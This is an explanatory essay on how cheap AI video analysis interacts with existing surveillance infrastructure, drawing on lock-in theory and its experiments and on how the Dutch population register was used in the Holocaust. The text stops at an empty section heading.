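# How today's data and surveillance infrastructure may constrain or enable more capable AI

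## What is being built, and what path dependence and lock-in mean

Surveillance infrastructure is the equipment, data and organisation that governments and companies use to observe people and keep records on them. It includes street cameras, licence-plate readers, identity systems, police databases and the commercial platforms that combine such records. Agencies and firms often bought these systems for narrow purposes, such as deterring shoplifters or collecting tolls. Newer AI can use the same equipment and records, so a city council's choice today about what to record and how long to keep it may partly determine what later AI can do, for whom, and how hard it would be to stop. Social scientists call such effects path dependence or lock-in, and use both terms loosely.

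### Five layers

A surveillance system has five layers:

1. Sensors pick up something about people. Cameras, microphones, plate readers and card terminals all belong here.
2. Stored data are what remains afterwards. How much remains depends on the retention period, the time for which an operator keeps data before deleting them.
3. Links connect a record in one database with a record in another, usually through something both hold, such as an identity number, a plate or a face.
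4. Interpretation turns records into a finding that somebody can use: this is the man from Tuesday's robbery, or this car has passed the clinic four times.
5. Action is what happens next. An officer stops the car, an agency refuses a benefit, or nobody does anything.

The system's data architecture consists of the choices about what data to collect, where to store it, how long to keep it, how to link it and who can query it.

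### Interpretation was the expensive layer

Cameras became cheap long before anyone could afford to review the footage. Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, cited an industry study that estimated that the United States had around 40 million cameras in 2014, or one for every 8.1 people. Nobody ever watches the vast majority of that footage. Live monitoring also works badly. Stanley quotes security experts at the US Justice Department, who warned that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes at a screen. Thousands of separate owners held the cameras, so following one person from shop to street to station took a lot of human effort. As a result, people on film remained "practically obscure", a phrase Stanley borrows from a Supreme Court case.

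An invented example gives the scale. A city runs 1,000 cameras around the clock, which produce 24,000 hours of video a day. If one person watches one feed for an eight-hour shift, the city needs 3,000 shifts a day. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour that comes to $480,000 daily, mostly for looking at empty pavements. (Real control rooms put many feeds in front of one guard, which costs far less and catches far less.)

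Software changes this calculation. In March 2025 Stanley put the price of having a general-purpose AI model analyse video at roughly 10 cents per hour of footage, or $2,400 a day for the invented city. At August 2026 prices, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's low-cost models, would do it for about $1,800 a day, or half that if the footage can wait for batch processing. Gemini models sample one frame a second by default, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026). Google's developer documentation page *Media resolution* gives a default of 70 tokens per frame for the Gemini 3 models, a token being the unit in which a model takes in data and the supplier bills for it. The city's 24,000 hours of daily footage contain 86.4 million seconds and therefore come to about 6 billion tokens, for which Google's price list charges $0.30 per million.

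List prices can be misleading, so it helps to check them against actual use. The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash*, a test by a group that monitors the world's news media, found that processing a full day of one television channel cost $4.55 on a more expensive model at low resolution. At that rate, a thousand feeds would cost $4,550 a day. This estimate and the one based on list prices differ by a factor of two or three, but that difference is small compared with $480,000.

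These figures cover only the cost of feeding video to the model. They leave out the model's written output, the network that carries the footage, and the people who check the results, and checking could be the larger cost. Suppose the software raises one false alarm per camera per day and a person needs three minutes to dismiss each. For 1,000 cameras, that is 50 hours of work a day, or a little over six eight-hour shifts. At twenty false alarms per camera, it is 125 shifts. Reliability was uneven when Stanley wrote in 2025. The trade analysts IPVM had tested one new product and found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". The models on sale have changed since, but any model given only one frame a second will still miss a quick movement.

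The ACLU of Massachusetts draws a stronger conclusion, that automation means the government "is no longer limited by the number of people it employs". This is close to true for interpreting data, but staff numbers can still limit how often the government acts on what it learns. A police force that learns of ten thousand offences a day still has only so many officers to send. Where the action is automatic, as with a fine by post, the staffing limit disappears too.

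Cheaper interpretation also makes existing cameras more valuable. When nobody watched the footage, a camera was useful only on the rare occasion when something happened in front of it. Software lets the same camera raise an alert or answer a typed request, such as Stanley's example of a man in a purple shirt with a violin case. Stanley reports that earlier video software recognised only a short list of objects on which its makers had laboriously trained it, while newer models accept ordinary language and can handle things outside any such list. A city that already owns 1,000 cameras needs to buy only the software, while a city without them must first buy cameras, poles and cabling. The first city's earlier purchase therefore gives it more reason to buy the software.

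Cheap AI need not entrench every part of the old system. If a general model can analyse video from any make of camera, the owner has less reason to keep the specialised software that came with the cameras. A city may therefore become more dependent on its sensors but less dependent on a single supplier of analysis software.

### Path dependence, weak and strong

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, found that political scientists used "path dependence" in two senses without saying which they meant. In the weak sense, what happened earlier affects which outcomes are possible later. Pierson takes an example from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, in which an organisation has signed up 40% of its potential members. Its position is very different depending on whether it used to have 100% or 10%. A path can be dependent in the weak sense without being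 hard to leave. An early step may even provoke a reaction against itself. A city that bans face recognition because its own cameras caused a scandal is path-dependent in this sense.

The strong sense of path dependence requires self-reinforcement. Pierson quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who says the term means nothing unless the costs of reversal become very high once a country has started down a track. She compares the process to climbing a tree, where a climber can turn back or clamber to another branch but tends to follow the branch she started on. Pierson identifies this with increasing returns, where each adoption of a system makes the next more attractive.

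Pierson illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After one red draw, the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two red draws it is 3/4. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but nobody can predict at the start where it will settle, and the early draws affect the result most. Pierson relies on the economist Brian Arthur, who formalised the idea in his work on competing technologies. A surveillance network could behave similarly. If police forces pool their plate-reader records, each force that joins makes the pool more useful to the next.

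The label "path dependence" is easy to apply too freely. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that an idea about small early advantages altering the course of history had grown to cover almost any process in which someone can find, or claim, increasing returns. A camera network's growth over twenty years, for example, isn't enough to show why it grew. Each camera may have made the next more worthwhile, or cameras may have become cheaper every year. In the second case, a city that started late would have ended up in the same place.

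In both senses, path dependence exists when earlier events or choices change which later outcomes are likely, even after the original reasons for those events or choices have gone. Increasing returns are one possible cause.

### Two definitions of lock-in

Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence in which leaving the current arrangement has become very costly or very unlikely. These two conditions are distinct and have separate definitions.

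The more familiar definition of lock-in is based on switching costs, which are the money, time, risk or lost function involved in moving to another system or doing without one. A police force that has kept ten years of case files in one company's format and trained every detective on that company's software has a high switching cost. By this definition, the force is locked in if that cost is more than it could reasonably bear.

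*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by probability instead. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. These are the probabilities an extremely well-informed observer would assign, so a society's ignorance of its own prospects doesn't alone count as uncertainty. The paper considers periods of millions of years because it argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can, would make it feasible for institutions to last that long. The definition works equally well over thirty years, which is a more natural timescale for a camera network.

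The two definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a country keeps a face database of every adult on the state's own servers, no other agency depends on it, and a technician could erase it in an afternoon. The switching cost is close to zero. Suppose also that every party with a chance of governing has come to support keeping it, and that the informed observer's estimate of its surviving thirty years has risen from 50% to 95%. The database is then locked in by the probability definition but not by the cost definition. If instead erasing it would wreck the tax and health systems, but a court with the power to order its removal was evenly divided, it would be locked in by the cost definition but not by the probability definition.

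Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, objects to defining lock-in as the inability to leave, because in some of the cases that matter most, powerful people could change course but won't. The essay prefers the probability definition but concedes that it has no sharp boundary, because nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". Lock-in is then a matter of degree and means a large amount of predictable path dependence. Limits on surveillance can also be locked in. If a constitutional court forbids a national face database and the chance of anyone ever building one collapses, the absence of that database is locked in.

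This difference affects which remedies work. Open file formats and shorter contracts improve reversibility by reducing switching costs. Reversibility is the practical ability to switch a system off, delete its data and remove its links at a bearable cost. These remedies do little if a government does not want to switch the system off.

### New purposes and new methods

Old infrastructure can acquire new importance through a change of purpose or a change of method. Function creep is a change of purpose, in which a system or its data is used beyond the purposes for which the system was introduced. Koops, a scholar of law and technology, observed that writers rarely define the term because everyone assumes that everyone else knows it. His own definition, in an abstract that The Living Library reproduces, is "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing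 system's proper activity". The word "imperceptibly" is important because people have no occasion to object to a change they don't notice. For example, a school might install cameras against burglars, and three years later the head teacher might be using them to check when staff arrive, though no single step looked like a decision to monitor teachers.

Bøge and Lauritsen argue in *Reassembling surveillance creep* that people see such creep as inevitable because of technological determinism, the belief that a technology spreads and changes society by its own internal logic. They point to rival accounts, including one by Dahl and Sætnan, in which creep happens partly because users are inventive. If particular people cause creep, others can refuse to, and researchers have to study cases to learn how often it happens.

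Retrospective analysis means running a newer method on data collected before the method existed. It can happen without function creep, as when detectives run better face-matching software on the tape of an old robbery. Axios' *AI is "awakening" surveillance cameras* (2019) listed searching past footage, alongside live alerts, as a use of the new software. In 2025, Stanley gave the example of the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated that a Gemini model could analyse all 68,000 images in his personal photo library for $1.68.

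Retention periods determine how far back such methods can search. The invented city holds 720,000 hours of footage at any time if it deletes footage after 30 days, and about 44 million hours if it keeps footage for five years. Software released next year can search everything the city has kept. At 10 cents an hour, searching five years of footage would cost about $4.4 million, which is a lot for a city but little for a national government. The price may fall further for targeted searches. In September 2026 Google introduced a mode in which the model selects which parts of a video to inspect, and PPC Land reports that tokens per query on one long-video test fell from 397,600 to 47,700 with slightly better accuracy. Google selected and ran that test itself, and its announcement cited no independent replication.

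### Three claims, and the case of restraint

Warnings about surveillance infrastructure and future AI usually contain three claims, which need different evidence:

- Current systems enable later uses. Support for this would be a later use that drew on sensors, records or links which would otherwise not have existed.
- Current systems rule out alternatives. This takes a comparison, because one has to know what a city or country would have chosen without the earlier investment.
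- These effects persist. Only long observation, or a serious attempt at removal, can show how long they last.

Any of them can hold without the others. For example, the invented city's cameras might make new searches possible while the council remains entirely free to remove the cameras, and it might do so after five years.

Infrastructure can also constrain surveillance. A sensor that counts pedestrians and transmits only the total leaves no faces for a later model to identify. When two agencies keep separate records under separate numbers, assembling a profile of one person is laborious, and the scattered ownership that Stanley described had the same effect unintentionally. The strongest of these restraints is not recording the data at all, because a future model cannot analyze footage that doesn't exist. A counting sensor that contains an ordinary camera is a weaker restraint, since a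 software update may be enough to make it record faces. Keeping records separate is weaker still. If two databases both hold photographs, software may be able to match the people in them without a shared number, and that matching gets cheaper as interpreting data in general does.

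## Formal models and laboratory experiments on lock-in

Researchers cannot observe how a city would have developed without its first cameras. Economists have tried to get around this problem with mathematical models, and later with small artificial markets in which paid students made the choices. The models show that an early choice can lock in under certain conditions. Economists still disagree about how often real markets meet those conditions, and they know less about how often governments do.

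### Two technologies and two kinds of buyer

The economist Brian Arthur published the standard model of lock-in in 1989, having already explained how it works in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must pick A or B and keep it. Half the buyers initially prefer A and half prefer B, but a technology is worth more to every buyer if more people have already chosen it. Nobody knows the order in which buyers will arrive, so the next one is equally likely to be of either type.

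Suppose the buyers are police forces and the technologies are two rival plate-reader networks. A city force gets a benefit of 12 from network A and 10 from network B, while a rural force gets 10 from A and 12 from B, so each type prefers one network by 2 before counting other members. Each force already in a network adds 0.1 to the benefit of joining it. At first, city forces join A and rural forces join B, and A's lead goes up and down by one at a time, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses.

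Then, by chance, several more city forces than rural ones come up for renewal, and A has 60 members to B's 40. A rural force would now get 10 + 6 = 16 from A and 12 + 4 = 16 from B. Once A gains one more member, rural forces join it too. Each new member makes A more attractive to the next force, so B never gains another member.

The tipping point is a lead of 20 forces, which is the intrinsic preference (2) divided by the return per adopter (0.1). The lead changes like a running tally of coin tosses, so it takes about 400 forces on average for either network to get that far ahead. If the two preferences are equally strong, each network has an even chance of winning. If rural forces preferred B by only 1, A would need a lead of only 10 and would win two times in three. An observer who knows every force's preferences can therefore predict that one network will take the whole market, but not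 which one.

Increasing returns produce this result. Arthur also modeled the opposite case, in which a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. His example is hydroelectric power, because the good dam sites are used first. In this case, the next buyers choose the technology that has fallen behind, so early luck averages out and the two technologies end up with equal shares.

Once a network has won, reversing the result gets steadily more expensive. If a government prefers B, it can pay forces to join it. A rural force already preferred B, so the payment it needs is only 0.1 times A's lead, minus 2, which is close to nothing at a lead of 20 and 8 at a lead of 100. A city force needs 4 more than a rural one. The last column below gives the total cost if the government pays every new force enough to win over either type, reduces the payment as the gap closes, and stops once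 B is 20 ahead, when new forces will join it without payment.

| A's lead | Payment that wins a rural force | Payment that wins a city force | Total cost of tipping the market to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4 | about 80 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 | about 245 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 | about 720 |

Overturning a lead five times as large costs nine times as much. At a lead of 100, a standing payment of only 10 attracts rural forces but not city ones, so the lead starts to wander again and the market is equally likely to tip back to A or over to B. Arthur likewise concludes that small subsidies won't revive the loser and large ones will drive out the winner.

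In this example neither network is better overall, so lock-in disappoints the rural forces but doesn't reduce the total benefit. Lock-in becomes wasteful when the two networks improve at different rates as they grow. Suppose every force is alike, A gives each force a benefit of 10 plus 0.01 per existing member, and B gives 9 plus 0.1 per existing member. The first force picks A because 10 beats 9, and so does every later one. Once A has 100 members, it gives 11. B would give 19 with as many members, but a force that joined it alone would get only 9. Even without any luck involved, forces that each choose sensibly end up together on the worse network.

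Arthur assumes that returns keep rising. If they level off, both technologies can survive. He also assumes that nobody owns either technology, so no supplier can cut prices to build an early lead or raise them after winning.

### The dispute over the keyboard

The best-known historical example is the typewriter keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his machine because the metal bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The gun maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines without such bars soon appeared. Some had a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet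 between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David attributes this to touch typing, which came in late in the 1880s and which its inventors adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. He names three conditions for lock-in. The first, technical interrelatedness, is that a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists who knew its layout were easy to hire. The second, economies of scale, is that the whole system became cheaper to use as more people learned the same layout. The third is that the investment in learning a layout was nearly irreversible, because retraining a typist on another one was expensive. Manufacturers could change their keyboards at little cost, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

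Changing the hardware does not remove that last condition. By the time David wrote, the Apple IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard to the Dvorak layout, which was patented in 1932 and which its supporters said was 20–40% faster. David doubted that many people would use the switch.

Economists disagree about whether QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. David relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. If they are right, QWERTY survived because nobody had a good reason to switch. David had offered the story only as an illustration, and he called it an open question how much of the world works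 the same way.

The two critics went on to separate three degrees of path dependence. An invented city with an ageing camera system can illustrate all of them:

- First degree: the cameras stand where they do because of where the old poles were, but no other arrangement would be better. The past explains the present, and nothing has gone wrong.
- Second degree: the city signed a 15-year storage contract, a much cheaper method came along two years later, and the council regrets the contract. Given what anyone knew at the time, it was a reasonable decision.
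- Third degree: a better arrangement was known and feasible, at the start or later, and the city failed to adopt it. This is an error that somebody could have put right.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the two milder forms are common, but argue that the third should be rare in markets. If a better option exists and switching is worth the cost, somebody stands to profit from organising the switch.

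That argument depends on private profit, so it is weaker when the buyer is a police department. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative finding to private markets and say that less is known about other settings. They also ask what "inferior" means. For surveillance, the answer depends on who is judging, since a plate-reader network that works very well for detectives may leave the drivers it records worse off.

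### Testing lock-in on students

Historical cases leave room for dispute over whether the losing technology was better, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter decides in advance which technology is better. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan gave this as a reason for their 2009 experiment, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). They could also control how long a head start lasted and run the same contest repeatedly.

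According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, 80 participants played in groups of four for 15 periods. For the first five periods only one platform was available, usually the worse one. After that, each player could choose freely between two platforms in every period.

The payoffs made it risky to move alone. Each group had two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers, and a player earned more when more players of the opposite type were on the same platform. In one version, after access fees, each player earned 9 points if all four were on the good platform and 7 if all four were on the bad one. A player who was the only one to leave the bad platform dropped from 7 points to 1.

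Even so, the group never got stuck on the worse platform in any of the 60 contests. When the better platform arrived late and charged more, it reached 90% of the market in four periods and stayed there. When the worse platform arrived late, it attracted some players for two periods and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting locked in to an inferior product, as is often said of the QWERTY keyboard, exists more in theory than in real markets.

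That conclusion depended on the payoffs. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, used the original software and instructions with 108 students in Norway and got much the same result with the original payoffs. They then raised one payoff in the version described above. A player who was the only one of their type on the bad platform, facing both players of the opposite type, like a lone seller with two buyers, now earned 19 points instead of 8. This should have changed nothing for a perfectly rational player, because the bad platform was already the best choice in that situation, and everyone together on the good platform was still a stable outcome. But the good platform's share stayed below 30% for the last ten periods.

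Heggedal and Helland attribute this to simple learning from experience. Players returned to whichever platform had recently paid well, and occasional high payoffs on the worse platform kept drawing them back. A head start for the worse platform also made players less likely to choose the better one, by 11 percentage points with the raised payoff and 9 points with the original payoffs, though the second estimate is less certain.

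This was not lock-in, because the groups with the raised payoff settled on neither the good platform nor the bad one. Even in the final round of the experiment, 27% of their players changed platform from one period to the next, against 4% with the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say explicitly that these were not QWERTY outcomes. The head start had an effect, which is path dependence in the weak sense, but it didn't keep players on either platform.

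The design may explain why. Players could change platform every period, and after five periods on the bad platform they had no files in its format, skills, or improvements from use to lose by leaving. Bozzo (2009) raised a similar objection on an economics blog soon after the first results appeared, pointing out that the payoffs don't fit increasing returns that come from learning by use or from a surrounding ecosystem of products. He argued that payoffs more like Arthur's would easily produce lock-in quickly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a head start alone needn't trap people who can see a better option and move at no cost, but they provide little evidence about whether a police force with ten years of case files would be locked in.

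### Why politics may hold on harder

Pierson argued that self-reinforcement should be more common in politics than in markets, partly because political action is collective. A shopper can change brands alone, but a citizen who dislikes a national identity database can leave it only if many others act too. Political institutions also impose many binding rules, and people and organisations build their plans around them. Those who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, increasing their advantage over time. Political results are also hard to measure. A firm that buys bad software can see the effect in its accounts, but a legislature that funds a bad watch-list may never find out, because nobody can count how many attacks it prevented.

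Pierson adds that the forces that correct mistakes in markets are weaker in politics. A city with badly organised police data faces no rival government that could take its place. Politicians often work to the next election, so a reform that costs money now and brings benefits in ten years attracts few of them. Designers of political institutions also often deliberately make them hard to change, through supermajorities, second chambers and constitutional courts.

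Pierson draws these reasons to expect more lock-in from how politics works. He did not measure how often lock-in happens. In the case of the last reason, a rule that makes a database hard to abolish may also make one equally hard to create.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, so much else depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. The subsidy table illustrates the second half of the dilemma, since a government that waits until the lead is 100 pays nine times as much. Collingridge thought prediction would often fail, so he advised decision-makers to favour choices they can easily correct once they learn more, rather than try harder to predict.

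Better AI makes the dilemma worse for surveillance, because the harm may depend on software that doesn't exist when a council buys the cameras. A council could study its system carefully and correctly find that officers rarely have time to search the footage, but three years later new software could search it for them.

### Where surveillance fits the model

Several sources of increasing returns in these models have close counterparts in surveillance.

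Shared data are the clearest source of increasing returns, as in the plate-reader example, but a larger pool helps a police force only if the added records are useful to it. A force in Maine may get a lot from New Hampshire's plate readers and almost nothing from Arizona's, so returns could level off once a network covers a region. In that case, Arthur's model allows several networks to coexist. *When Do Markets Tip?*, a later model of platform competition, predicts a single dominant platform when one is better than the others and each participant uses only one. Police forces can subscribe to more than one network, so they don't necessarily meet the second condition.

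Trained staff resemble David's typists. A department can't resell its investment in teaching detectives one system's searches and shortcuts, and new recruits have a reason to learn whatever system most departments use. Better AI may weaken this source of lock-in. If officers can question any system in ordinary English, they have less to relearn when the system changes.

Common standards matter for a related reason. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared the information channels and codes that an organisation needs to highly durable capital equipment. An agency's offence codes, identity numbers and reporting forms are similarly long-lasting. Software can translate one set of codes into another, but somebody still has to decide whether one agency's "suspect" means the same as another's "person of interest".

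Arthur's model leaves out suppliers with a stake in the outcome, who probably strengthen lock-in. A company that expects to profit from a city for twenty years can afford to give away the first year's cameras. It can also lobby or make records hard to export. But suppliers' self-interest can also weaken lock-in, since a rival may pay a city's switching costs to win the contract. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on this mechanism.

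The analogy fails in an important respect, because a legislature can close a national database by passing a law, whereas nobody was in a position to abolish QWERTY. Arthur's buyers are stuck because each decides alone, and the government in his model can only influence them one at a time. His opening example is an island where drivers settle by chance on one side of the road, and he notes that small inducements to individual drivers would not move them. But a parliament can order everyone to change sides at once, as Sweden did in 1967. Since a legislature has similar power over a database, the size of the database's lead over its alternatives doesn't matter in the same way. Surveillance systems that last may do so because legislators want them or because too many people can block repeal. Pierson's argument covers both of these causes, which Arthur's model leaves out.

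Surveillance systems also differ from keyboards in who is harmed by a bad choice. In the keyboard story, typists suffered from the bad layout themselves, so they had a motive to switch. Police choose a camera network, but the people it records have to live with it. A system can harm the public while satisfying every adopter, and in that case making it easier to switch won't lead anyone to do so.

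### What reversibility is worth

Collingridge advises preferring choices that can be corrected later, but a system that is easy to remove is often a little less useful. For example, short retention periods lose some old evidence, and separate databases take longer to search. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when being able to correct a choice is worth this loss of usefulness.

There are two periods. A permanent system yields a benefit of 10 in each. With probability p, somebody abuses its power in the second period, and then the benefit disappears and society loses 100. A reversible system yields only 8 per period, but if abuse threatens, the government can dismantle it at a cost of 5 and avoid the loss. The expected values are:

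- Permanent: 10 + 10(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 110p
- Reversible: 8 + 8(1 − p) − 5p = 16 − 13p

The reversible system is better when 97p > 4, that is, when the chance of abuse is above about 4%. The threshold is low because the reversible system gives up at most 4 points and can save 95. If the possible loss were 1,000, the threshold would be about 0.4%.

So far the calculation assumes that the government dismantles the system whenever it should, but that government may be the one abusing it. Let q be the probability that the government does dismantle the system in the bad case. If it doesn't, society loses 100, just as it would with the permanent system. At a 10% chance of abuse, the permanent system is worth 9 and the reversible one 5.2 + 9.5q, so the reversible one is worth more only if q is above 40%.

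| Chance of abuse | Permanent system | Reversible system, if dismantling is certain | How likely dismantling must be for the reversible system to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.8 | 15.7 | it never wins |
| 5% | 14.5 | 15.4 | above 82% |
| 10% | 9.0 | 14.7 | above 40% |
| 20% | −2.0 | 13.4 | above 19% |

The calculation should use the probability that a government already abusing the system would honour a promise to dismantle it. If an ordinary government would do so nine times in ten, and an abusive one only twice in ten, the right figure is 20%. At a 10% chance of abuse, the reversible system is then worth 7.1, less than the permanent one, because the city has paid every year for an option to dismantle that it probably can't use when it needs to. A switch that a court or another level of government can operate may therefore be worth more than a cheaper one controlled by the agency that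 runs the system.

Reversibility is also worth less when people act late. If half the damage is done before anyone dismantles the system, perhaps because somebody has already copied the data, q has to be above 84% when the chance of abuse is still 10%.

The comparison leaves out the option of building nothing, which is worth zero. With these numbers, the permanent system is worth less than building nothing once the chance of abuse passes about 18%. A reversible system that nobody would ever dismantle reaches that point at about 15%, because it carries the same risk and yields less.

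## Historical cases of records and wiretap systems used for new purposes

The calculation of the value of reversibility used an invented probability of abuse. Real cases can't supply the true probability, but they show how people have used systems for purposes the builders never planned. There is good evidence on four cases: a Dutch population register, a census, telephone networks with built-in wiretapping, and the databases of a government that collapsed. The questions for each case are why the system was built, what it held or allowed, who used it later, and what would have happened without it. The last question is the hardest, and historians have argued over it most in the Dutch case.

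### The Dutch population register

From 1850, every Dutch municipality had to keep a population register. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) examines whether registration helped the Nazis murder Jews. It describes how clerks moved from address registers to loose family cards and then, in 1938, to a separate card for each person. Residents had to report every change of address or marital status. The cards also showed who belonged to one of the two Jewish congregations.

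In 1938 H. W. Methorst, then head of the national statistics office, described a system for ordinary administration that would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal work and help social research. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes him in a survey of how governments have misused population data.

Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, and its officials soon wanted a list of all Jews by name. They first planned to compile one from the population registers, which would have required no cooperation from Jews. J. L. Lentz, the Dutch official who ran the inspectorate of those registers, advised against it. The Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, but the register cards recorded only whether someone belonged to a congregation, and Lentz said that tracing descent through older records would take years. So in January 1941 the occupiers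 ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to the mayor. About 160,800 people did, and the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as Jews.

The list therefore came from a compulsory sign-up, not the pre-war cards, but the register still mattered. According to Tammes, very few people failed to sign up, partly because many assumed officials could find them in existing records anyway. Clerks then put a "J" and a small clip on the cards of those classed as Jews, which made the cards quick to pick out. Residents had to report every move, so the addresses stayed current. In 1942 the municipalities sent lists with exact addresses to the office organising the deportations. Most Jews received a summons at that address, or police came there to fetch them.

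Lentz based his advice on the cost of clerical labour. Software that links digitised family records could probably do most of that work quickly, so an occupier who captured a modern register might not need anyone to come forward.

### How much the register mattered

About three in four Jews in the Netherlands died, a far higher share than in Belgium or France. The numbers below come from Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, an essay for the Anne Frank House, and the details of registration from Tammes. (Seltzer and Anderson give death rates of 73%, 40% and 25%.)

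| Country | Jewish population | Share who died | Registration of Jews | Deported Jews arrested by the country's own police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 74% | Compulsory sign-up in 1941, with a complete population register to check it against | 1 in 4 |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 38% | Separate register of Jews, in which all municipalities took part | 1 in 6 |
| France | 320,000 | 25% | Compulsory sign-up from 1940; no census of religion since 1872 | 2 in 3 |

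Seltzer and Anderson argue that the registration system and the identity cards linked to it played an important part in the high death toll among Jews in the Netherlands. They note that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration.

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) found that, across the country, Jews of German nationality were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. Croes and Tammes matched wartime registration lists for 126,619 people against a memorial book of the dead. German Jews did better in Amsterdam, where they held posts on the Jewish Council, the body through which the occupiers gave orders to the Jewish population. But refugees who never registered don't appear on the lists, so this result can't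 directly refute the claim that staying off them saved people. About 14,500 German Jews did register, which suggests that few people managed to stay off the lists.

Croes argues mainly from local differences in survival. Only 12% of the Jews of Winschoten survived, compared with 25% in Amsterdam, 52% in Enschede and 67% in Zeist. Officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, so he concludes that registration can't explain the low national rate. This conclusion goes too far, because uniform registration may have lowered survival in both Winschoten and Zeist even though it can't explain the difference between them.

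He puts more weight on the hunt for people in hiding. By his estimate, at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands hid, and the German police and their Dutch helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium, where a similar number hid, at most 8,240 were caught. Griffioen and Zeller dispute the 12,000 because it seems to include people arrested for breaking the curfew or failing to wear the star. They think the police caught about a third of those in hiding, which would remove most of the difference between the two countries.

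Griffioen and Zeller's own explanation starts with who controlled the deportations. In the Netherlands the German police had almost sole authority, and they deceived people by issuing tens of thousands of provisional exemptions and later withdrawing them one by one. Many Jews therefore thought they were safe until it was too late to hide. In Belgium the police relied on violent raids, which drove the remaining Jews underground at once. Dutch networks for hiding people grew only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the Germans had already taken most of the victims. Griffioen and Zeller don't mention registration in this essay, though Tammes notes that their dissertation counts it among the important factors.

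Tammes tested whether registration was essential to deporting or killing Jews in 21 countries and territories that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. He sorted them by whether officials registered Jews beforehand, did so late or only in part, or never did. Registration does not appear to have been essential, because between 90% and 100% of Jews died in three of the four territories that had none. In much of eastern Europe, the killers forced people into ghettos or shot them near their homes, and local collaborators told them who was Jewish. Few Jews died in the fourth territory, Denmark. German soldiers raided the Jewish community's offices for names and found little, news of the planned round-up leaked, and resistance groups took about 7,200 of the country's 8,000 Jews to Sweden by boat.

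On average, the death rate was about 11 percentage points higher with each step towards less registration, although a trend of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.196). This refutes the claim that the Nazis could not have murdered Jews without registering them. It is weaker evidence about whether registration helped the Nazis in western Europe, where the police had to find people who lived among their neighbours and summon or fetch them from home. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% margin of error on the 11-point estimate at about 17 points either way. Full registration could therefore have raised the death rate by as much as 12 points compared with none, or almost 17,000 people in the Netherlands, without the test finding a significant effect.

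Tammes also compared Dutch municipalities and again found no significant effect. He still accepts that the high Dutch death toll seems partly due to registration, because the marked and constantly updated cards made people easy to trace.

The evidence from Belgium is also mixed. Antwerp hired forty extra staff and copied changes from the population register into its register of Jews every day. In Antwerp, 65% of Jews died, compared with 37% in Brussels. One of the historians Tammes cites attributes this partly to Antwerp's earlier and more accurate registration, and others add that its police were more willing to help with arrests. A city that helps with registration is likely to help with arrests too, so their effects are hard to separate.

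Without the pre-war register, the Germans would almost certainly have registered Dutch Jews anyway, as they did in Belgium and France, but they would probably have missed more people and had more out-of-date addresses. A French official thought about 10% of Jews in France had not signed up. Nobody has a sound way to estimate how many more people would have survived because of those differences. The register seems to have made the Dutch deportations easier, but the evidence doesn't support the common claim that it decided their outcome.

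### Destroying the Dutch records

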